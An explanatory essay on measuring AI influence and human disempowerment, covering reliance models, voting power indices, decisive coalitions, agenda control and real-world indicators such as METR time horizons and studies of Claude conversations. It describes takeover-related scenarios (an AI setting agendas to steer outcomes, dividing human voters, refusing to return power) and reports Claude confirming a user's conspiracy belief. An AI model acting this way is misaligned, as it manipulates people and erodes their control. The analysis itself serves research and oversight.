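For the person, Oberman uses the guarantee described earlier, with a separate value for each goal the person might have. To calculate it, we let the person choose the best plan they can without relying on the advice, then assume the AI sends the messages that are worst for that goal.

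He uses separate definitions for the AI and the person because neither works for both. If we measured the AI by the value it could secure, we would credit it with what the person could have achieved alone. If we measured the person by shifts in the course of events, we would miss messages that change nothing now but leave the person less able to resist later.

In his smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy task worth nothing. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. An AI that recommends the easy task persuades them with probability ε, so its power is ε and the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

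Suppose the AI always recommends the hard task. The person does it every round, just as they would have alone, and loses nothing. But their guarantee is still 1 − ε, because they would follow the advice just as often if it became harmful. A researcher who looked only at results would find no difference between this person and someone who never listens to the AI.

ε also changes over time, because people tend to rely more on advice as they get used to it. Oberman describes this with a simple rule:

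next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

- η (eta) is the share of the remaining gap that each message closes. It is higher for messages that are flattering or encourage dependence.
- δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round.

The table starts with a person who ignores the AI completely, and sets η to 0.1.

| Rounds of advice | Share of behaviour that follows the AI | Value the person can guarantee | Share that follows the AI if 5% of reliance fades each round |
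|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The AI's measured power would be 0 on the first day and 0.65 after ten rounds, although the AI itself hadn't changed. Both definitions hold ε fixed at its present value, so they give the AI's power at one moment and don't predict how it will change. For a forecast, we also need η and δ. The AI's share approaches 1 if reliance never fades, but levels off at two thirds if 5% fades each round.

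After seven rounds, the AI's power is 0.52 and the person's guarantee is 0.48. The two numbers have different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether the AI has become more powerful than the person. The AI's power is a share of probability, and the person's guarantee is an amount of value. If the task were worth 10 instead of 1, the guarantee would be 4.8 and the AI's power would still be 0.52. If the person valued both tasks equally, their guarantee would stay at 1 however much they followed the AI. Oberman's definitions can show that an AI's influence over someone is growing, or that the person is losing control, but they don't directly measure which of the two has more power.

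### Small shifts over a long time

A small shift at each round can add up to a large one. Suppose a person is in a good situation that would last indefinitely, but at each round there is a 5% chance that they follow the AI's advice into a permanently bad one. After 14 rounds, they are more likely than not to be in the bad situation, even though their reliance on the AI never grows. By Oberman's definition, the AI's power is 0.31 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.83 with a discount factor of 0.99. Looking only one round ahead would give 0.05.

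This example also shows that reliance is only part of a person's possible loss. Once in the bad situation, they could stop listening to the AI and still be unable to get back. Oberman therefore splits the total loss into the damage from where the AI has already steered the world and the reduction in what the person can guarantee from there. He subtracts a credit if the AI is more helpful than the worst case.

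The model doesn't cover people who use a message as information instead of obeying it. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In the model, this is neither following the advice nor ignoring it. The model also doesn't cover advice that changes what people want. Using a single ε is another simplification, as Oberman admits, because someone might trust an AI about cooking but not about money.

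His baseline also goes out of date. He always compares a person with what they could do alone before they had the AI, but people lose skills they don't use. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, she can't work out the route alone. If she had never used the assistant, she would still know the way, so compared with that world it has barely changed where she ends up. But if it stopped working today, she would be lost. The longer she uses it, the more these two baselines differ, so anyone estimating its influence over her needs to state which one they used.

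## Power in groups, measured by votes, coalitions and agendas

Groups such as governments, company boards and committees make many of the decisions that shape the future, and a member's influence depends on how the other members behave. Political scientists have tried to measure power among people since the 1950s, and researchers have recently extended their methods to groups that include AI systems.

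### Dahl's measure

Suppose a man on a street corner orders every car to drive on the right. All the drivers comply, but he has no power over them, because they would have done it anyway. A policeman who makes the same cars turn off when they would normally go straight on does have power over them. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), used this contrast to define the amount of power that A has over B:

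M = p₁ − p₂

- p₁ is the probability that B does a particular thing if A takes a particular action.
- p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't take that action.

In Dahl's example, a professor threatens to fail a student, Jones, unless he reads a book over the holidays. If the threat raises the chance that Jones reads it from 1% to 99%, the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, asking politely gives the professor no power. When B has only two possible responses, the absolute value of M equals Oberman's total variation.

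M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a father whose son always responds to requests to stay home and mow the lawn by going swimming. M doesn't depend on what the father intended, so it measures how much he changes his son's behavior rather than how well he gets his son to do what he wants.

Dahl also required that A do something and that there be some connection between A and B. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and the manipulation of information. For example, a parliament might drop a bill because it expects a veto, even though the president has said nothing. The business owners that Lukes and Haglund describe, who constrain a government just by carrying on with business, also have this kind of influence.

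### Comparing power in different domains

Dahl thought M could rank two people's power if both were trying to get the same response from comparable people. For example, suppose a Senate majority leader can raise the chance that most of his party's senators support a bill from 0.6 to 0.8, while a professor's efforts leave it at 0.6. The majority leader then has more power over those senators on that bill.

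Most comparisons of power involve more than a change in probability, because people also differ in how many others they can influence and in what they can get them to do, which Dahl called the *scope* of their power. Dahl could almost always get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the change in probability, the number of people and the scope into one scale, so he thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable.

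Counting the responses a person can get, or the people they can influence, isn't enough to compare their power with someone else's. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe and to brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. It isn't obvious that Dahl's two responses count for more than the neighbour's one. Influence over 49 undergraduates also isn't equivalent to influence over 49 senators. The strictest rule Dahl considers is a form of dominance, in which one person's scope (the set of responses they can get) is greater than another's only if it contains every response in the other's and at least one more.

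The Carnegie Endowment similarly calls a single overall quantity of national power a category mistake. The problem would be at least as bad for AI, because one system might slightly change what millions of people buy while another sets interest rates for one central bank. Dahl argued that researchers have to choose what to compare based on what they want to find out.

Even within one domain, votes may be misleading evidence of influence. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself as evidence. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon", who always guessed what the majority would do and voted with it, would come top of this ranking without influencing anyone. Likewise, if an AI adviser recommends whatever a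 committee was about to decide, the committee will accept all its recommendations, so a low override rate doesn't prove that the AI has influence.

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure of power also needs two kinds of cost. The *cost* of A's power over B is what A gives up to acquire or use it. The *strength* of A's power is what B would lose by not complying.

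Suppose two lobbyists can each raise the chance of winning a vote by 0.3, one with a phone call and the other by spending a year's budget. They have the same M, but the first can do it again tomorrow. Or suppose two companies follow an AI system's advice equally often. One could ignore the advice with a few hours' extra work, while the other would have to close because only the AI can run its warehouses. The AI has much stronger power over the second company, although M may be the same until the company tries to refuse.

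Harsanyi's companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962), extended these ideas to groups whose members all have some power over one another. In these groups, the strength of a person's power depends on the incentives they can offer the others to agree to their proposals. Harsanyi showed that this measure generalises the earlier Shapley–Shubik index, which economists and political scientists use to study voting.

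### Counting votes

Suppose a committee has an AI with two votes and three humans with one vote each, and a proposal needs three of the five votes to pass. The AI has 40% of the votes, but both standard indices give it 50% of the power. Each human has 20% of the votes and about 17% of the power.

The *Banzhaf index* counts how often each voter is critical across all the groups of voters that could pass a proposal. A voter is critical to a group if the group would lose without them.

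| Who votes yes | Number of such groups | Total votes | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and one human | 3 | 3 | The AI and that human |
| The AI and two humans | 3 | 4 | The AI |
| The AI and all three humans | 1 | 5 | Nobody |
| All three humans without the AI | 1 | 3 | Each human |

The AI is critical in six groups. Each human is critical in two, once in the group with only the AI and once in the group with only the other two humans. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the AI's share is 6/12 and each human's is 2/12.

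The *Shapley–Shubik index* imagines the voters joining the yes side one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each voter brings the total up to three. Four voters can join in 24 orders, and the AI comes first, second, third and last in six orders each:

- If the AI joins first, the total is two, and the next human settles the vote.
- If the AI joins second, it raises the total from one to three and settles the vote.
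- If the AI joins third, it raises the total from two to four and settles the vote.
- If the AI joins last, the three humans have already won.

So the AI settles the vote in 12 of the 24 orders and each human settles it in four, which again gives shares of one half and one sixth.

The Banzhaf count is closely related to Dahl's M. If each human tosses a coin to decide how to vote, a proposal passes with probability 7/8 when the AI supports it and 1/8 when the AI opposes it. M is the difference, 0.75. The AI is critical in six of the eight ways the humans could vote, which is also 0.75.

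Changing the number of votes needed changes the AI's power, and can make the indices disagree.

| Votes needed | AI's share of the votes | AI's Banzhaf share | AI's Shapley–Shubik share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 40% | 25% | 25% |

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which voters could join a coalition as equally likely. Neither assumption comes from evidence about how a real committee votes. When three votes are needed and the three humans always vote together, the AI's votes never matter. If two of the humans always cancel each other out, the AI decides every proposal. The same number of votes can therefore give the AI anything from no influence to complete control, depending on how divided the humans are. An AI that could turn the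 humans against one another would gain power without gaining a vote. Copies of one AI system that hold separate votes might also act as a single voter.

In the eight-outcome example, whoever holds the controls is the only voter and has 100% of the power on both indices. The AI's longer list makes no difference, because voting indices measure who decides, regardless of how much there is to decide.

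### Coalitions of humans and AI systems

Even when a group doesn't count votes, we can ask which of its members could together settle a matter. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, does this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a choice whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any one member left.

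Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things over time:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a choice;
- the size of minimal coalitions, or how few members are enough;
- the composition of minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human.

They also describe three ways in which AI could reduce human agency. *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer humans have decision-making roles. Bales uses the word more broadly, for the whole species' loss of influence. *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power and so join the decisive groups. *AI agenda control* means that AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide.

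The committee shows how the metrics change when members gain or lose the vote. Suppose it starts with three humans, then admits the AI with two votes, then loses two humans one at a time. A proposal always needs more than half of the votes to pass.

| Members | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Smallest size | AI's Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 2 of 3 | Any two humans | 2 | 0% |
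| Three humans and the AI | 3 of 5 | The AI and any human, or all three humans | 2 | 50% |
| Two humans and the AI | 3 of 4 | The AI and either human | 2 | 60% |
| One human and the AI | 2 of 3 | The AI alone | 1 | 100% |

When the first human leaves, the remaining humans can no longer pass anything without the AI. The smallest winning coalition still has two members, and the AI's Banzhaf share rises only from 50% to 60%. The list of minimal winning coalitions shows the change much more clearly, because the only all-human coalition is no longer on it.

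This matters for Moon and Boudreaux's suggestion that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would still allow the committee in the third row, where the humans can block the AI but can't act without it. Requiring that some all-human coalition remain decisive would rule out that committee.

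Counting who takes each decision can also overstate what people have lost. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) models a human and an AI who share control of a task. The model measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the two differ in their probabilities of choosing each action. The AI acts if the difference is small, and the human acts if it is large. In between, the difference is the probability that the human acts, so at 0.4 the human acts 40% of the time.

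An AI under this arrangement might take nearly every action yet change very little, because it acts mostly when the human would have done much the same. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action. The arrangement protects the human less if they gradually adopt the AI's views, since their choices then differ less from the AI's and the AI acts more often.

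### When a loss becomes irreversible

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and suggest monitoring how far a group is from it. The committee reaches this state in the last row of the table, when the AI can decide everything alone.

The distance alone can't show whether humans have lost power to AI systems, because a group with a human dictator also has a single minimal coalition. So does a jury that must be unanimous, since only all twelve jurors together can reach a verdict. The distance therefore has to be combined with information about who is in the coalition.

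The humans may also lose the ability to reverse the process before the AI gains complete control. If the committee votes on its own membership, the three humans in the second row can still expel the AI by voting together. After one of them leaves, the other two can't expel the AI or bring back their colleague unless the AI agrees, so the process becomes irreversible one step before the AI gains complete control. But if a company board outside the committee can rewrite the committee's rules, even the last step is reversible. Whether the process becomes irreversible therefore depends on whether we include the board in the model.

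In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why humans might not regain control. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back. People would depend more on the systems and might have lost the skills to do without them. And removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complicated.

Only the first of these appears directly in a list of decisive coalitions. The others require evidence about people and institutions. A model described by MIT suggests one way skills could disappear. In the model, people learn less when an AI system gives them good answers, and their learning maintains a community's shared general knowledge. A moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but a very accurate one does more harm than good. There can also be a tipping point, because general knowledge has a critical threshold.

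Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish present influence from the chance of losing it permanently. People might have little influence now but a good chance of recovering it, or a lot of influence and a high chance of losing it for good. The coalition metrics describe the present state, so they aren't enough to forecast a permanent loss.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutions needed to do so. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was also developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He didn't describe how an audit would work, but the report recommends benchmarks to test whether AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options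 that humans see.

Such an audit would have to examine both the model and how an organisation uses it. The same model could have two votes on one committee, advise another and only take minutes for a third. Testing it before release could show how persuasive it is or how it selects options, but not which coalitions it will join.

### Setting the agenda without a vote

Now suppose the AI has no votes but chooses what three humans vote on. Each human has one vote, and two votes are enough to win. No group needs the AI's votes to win, so the AI scores zero on both voting indices.

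Suppose the humans can choose among outcomes 1, 7 and 8 of the eight-outcome example, and rank them like this:

| Human | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Cara | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Two of the three voters prefer 7 to 8, two prefer 8 to 1, and two prefer 1 to 7. The AI arranges a vote between two outcomes, then a vote between the winner and the remaining outcome. If it starts with 8 against 1, 8 wins and then loses to 7. Starting with 1 against 7 leads to 8, and starting with 7 against 8 leads to 1. The AI can get any of the three outcomes, which gives it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment.

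The AI can keep this control even if the humans think ahead. If they vote in the first round with the second in mind, each order leads to a different outcome from before, but the three orders still lead to three different outcomes. An AI that can predict their votes can choose the order that leads to the outcome it wants. It has less control if two of the humans have the same favourite, because that outcome then wins in any order unless the AI keeps it off the ballot.

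An agenda-setter can also exploit a bad status quo. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) studies a mediator that proposes compromises for people to accept or reject. In its simplest model, each person votes for the proposal or the status quo, whichever is closer to their ideal. Suppose three people want to spend 4, 5 and 9 million on a project that now gets nothing, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. Any proposal between 0 and 10 million would pass. A mediator aiming for high spending could get 9.9 million, although two of the three people want to spend 5 million or less. If current spending were already 5 million, the mediator could not change it, because no other proposal would pass.

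*Game Theory and Power Theory* (Balzer, 1992) helps explain why voting indices miss this kind of power. Game theory takes the rules as given, including the options open to each player, so changing them starts a different game. Balzer also suggests that players who are roughly equal and independent of one another are more likely to respect fixed rules. People who rely on an AI system to tell them what their options are may not fit that description.

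Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control as a separate mechanism, which the indices do not. But if we apply their metrics only to the final vote, the result is the same as without the AI, because any two humans form a minimal coalition and no minimal coalition includes an AI.

We can fix this by treating the choice of options as part of the decision. An outcome then wins only if the AI proposes it and two humans vote for it, so every minimal winning coalition consists of the AI and two humans. The AI's Banzhaf share rises from 0% to 40%, and its Shapley–Shubik share rises from 0% to 50%. This is a large improvement, but these shares still reflect only the AI's veto. They don't show that the AI could get any of the three outcomes, because coalition measures don't include the humans' preferences.

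The repair also requires a list of the options the AI could have put forward. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. Somebody would have to search for options independently and compare them with the ones the AI put forward.

*A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) measures a player's power by how much the outcome changes when that player's preferences change. The AI has a lot of power over the committee by this measure, because if its favourite changed from 7 to 8, the result would too. An auditor could test a real system by instructing it to favour different options and comparing the committee's decisions, which would be much harder with a senator. The test would show how much power the AI's role gives it, but not which options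 it would favour without the instructions.

An AI system could also be the voting rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which takes in people's preferences and returns a collective decision. The AI then belongs to no coalition, and the decisive coalitions are the groups of people whose preferences determine its answer. This model works well if the AI follows a rule that those people accept. If a company chose the rule without consulting them, or the AI departs from it, listing only human coalitions would make the people look more powerful than they are. The paper argues that developers face collective decisions repeatedly while building a machine-learning system, so social choice theory can also be applied to how they choose the rule.

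### Influence without a decision

Even with these repairs, a coalition measure applies only when someone has a choice to make, and it can't detect an AI that changes what people want before they vote. An open textbook from KPU calls this the third dimension of power, in which the powerful avoid conflict by shaping how others understand their situation. Suppose Ben talks to an AI system for several months and comes to like outcome 7 best. Outcome 7 now wins in any order, although the committee has the same members, votes and options as before. Dahl's M could register the change only if somebody could estimate what Ben would otherwise have wanted.

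Some outcomes arise without a collective decision. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes systems that settle into an equilibrium none of their participants wanted, such as an endless arms race. Each government may fully control its own military budget, but no coalition voted for the race. Similarly, thousands of employers could each decide to let an AI system screen job applicants. Even if we identified the decisive coalition inside every company, none of them would have decided how the whole country hires.

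Coalition measures also don't distinguish legal authority from the ability to use it. They would still count a minister as a member of every decisive coalition if the minister could legally reject a budget written by an AI system but had no staff left to write another.

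## Indicators of AI influence in the world today

Nobody can list everything that AI systems and people could each bring about in a real economy, so researchers have to track their influence through indicators that may correlate with it. Which indicators are useful depends on where human influence comes from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people have much of their influence because economies, cultures and states have never been able to run without them.

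### Why participation gives people influence

People steer society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible mechanism matters more. Companies sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour.

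Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxes and can give less weight to what their citizens want. Ideas have also always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them.

If AI systems came to do all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose influence in all three areas even if no AI tried to seize it. Firms that insisted on human oversight might lose business to firms that didn't. Fixing the problem in one area could make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would come to rely on a state that no longer needed them.

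People could grow richer throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even basic necessities. Household income would reveal absolute disempowerment but could keep rising during relative disempowerment, so the usual measures of prosperity aren't enough to detect both.

The link between work and influence may be looser than this argument suggests. Most retired people don't work, but they still have votes and property, and politicians compete for their support. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, as every state so far has.

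They propose tracking human influence in each area separately:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; how well AI systems can persuade people or invent ideologies |
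| State | The complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; how far democratic mechanisms still change outcomes |

They would also look for effects that cross from one area to another, such as AI systems taking part in lobbying. But they acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also leave open how to tell whether AI is extending people's abilities or displacing their influence. Companies and governments already collect narrower data, mostly on what AI systems can do, who uses them, how much work they take over and how people behave when talking to them.

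### What AI systems can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of capability called the *time horizon*. It expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the time a human expert would need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
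2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write the usual form of this curve as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

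An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. It isn't how long the agent can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

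When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned in November that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

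According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for influence because choosing what to do usually takes more judgement than carrying out a well-specified task.

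The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of four hours could really be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

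Time horizon is also an uneven scale, so a system with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, let alone twice as influential. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

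Real work seems to be harder for AI agents than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A 50% horizon based on these tasks would be a few hours at most. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. However, researchers may hand over different kinds of tasks as agents improve, so OpenAI's rates may not compare the same work over time.

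Like universal intelligence, even a perfectly measured time horizon would show only what an AI system could do if somebody gave it the task and the tools. But a recommendation algorithm that couldn't complete any of METR's tasks can still affect what millions of people watch.

### How many firms use AI

Adoption figures show where AI has at least some opportunity to affect events. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that do at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A government working paper described by TechInformed (2026) put it at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. Six months earlier, slightly over 20% of firms had expected to be using AI by then, so their forecast was quite accurate.

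Other ways of counting give much higher figures for about the same period:

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The second is the share of employees whose firm uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves, and it is higher than the first because large firms are more likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the third figure, from a survey of individuals. Employees can use a chatbot for work even if their employer would tell the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't use AI.

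Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks whether the business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. If the two series are joined, some of the apparent growth in AI use will therefore come from the change in wording.

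These surveys count a firm that uses AI to draft the occasional advertisement the same as one that lets AI set all its prices. If a firm moves from the first use to the second, the adoption rate doesn't change, because the firm already counted as a user. Adoption can therefore level off while AI systems continue to gain influence inside the firms that use them.

### How much work people delegate

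Figures for delegated work come closer to measuring this change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index for its own research and development, and uses Claude models to rate the work. If they tend to overrate what other Claude models do, the index will be too high, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises the findings. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

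Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because people gave quick answers and partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would be only about twice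 as fast.

Overall rates also hide large differences between tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing some of the code that runs finished models. An agent may monitor a training run for hours without deciding anything, whereas one that chooses which run to launch could greatly affect the next model in a few minutes. Counting hours of work would give the first agent more weight.

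OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing resources or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The amount they would give up resembles Harsanyi's strength of power, which is what someone would lose by refusing to comply. The answers suggest that whoever could withdraw the agents would have considerable power over these researchers. But people would give up a lot to keep any tool that helps them do what they want, so the answers could also show how much the agents empower them.

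Delegation extends well beyond AI companies. In *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, eWeek reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't show that people have permanently lost influence, because they may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A count of automated tasks doesn't measure any of these.

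### How people defer to AI in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* looks for lost influence in conversations. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Deference alone doesn't meet this definition. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's advice isn't disempowered if the advice serves what the patient cares about.

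Losing a skill isn't enough either. The researchers give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Oberman's driver can't find her way without an AI assistant, but by this definition she has lost nothing important as long as the assistant takes her where she wants to go. Oberman's own measure would show a large loss, because she can no longer guarantee getting there.

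The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Since transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was targeting them.

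Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. The model detected that people had acted on distorted beliefs, or shown similar signs, in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they had taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always go back to the chat to say so.

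Rating errors could also inflate the figures. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. In the researchers' checks, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is good agreement but can't rule out an error rate this small.

Low rates can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was any less affected.

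The researchers also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If people tend to like conversations that put their judgement at risk, their satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether they are keeping their influence.

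A benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) tests how well AI assistants support a user's agency. Giving every assistant the same test avoids the problem of a changing mix of users. However, the benchmark only measures how the assistants behave, so we would still need data from real conversations to find out what happens to people.

### Telling empowering use from disempowering use

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed indicators don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, they might not lose any power that matters, and many would welcome the help. The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

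This objection applies to most of the figures above, including those for delegated work. It applies less to *Who's in Charge?*, which looks at whether a conversation might lead people away from their own values. But that study covers individual chats, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole economies and states.

The post also suggests measuring how well people can predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result, which is more like curating. A commenter compares a piano with software for editing sound waves directly. The software offers far more options because it can produce any sound, but a composer can do much more with the piano. A good interface gives people power by letting them know what their actions will do, as the labels on the AI's buttons do in Heitzig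 and Potham's model.

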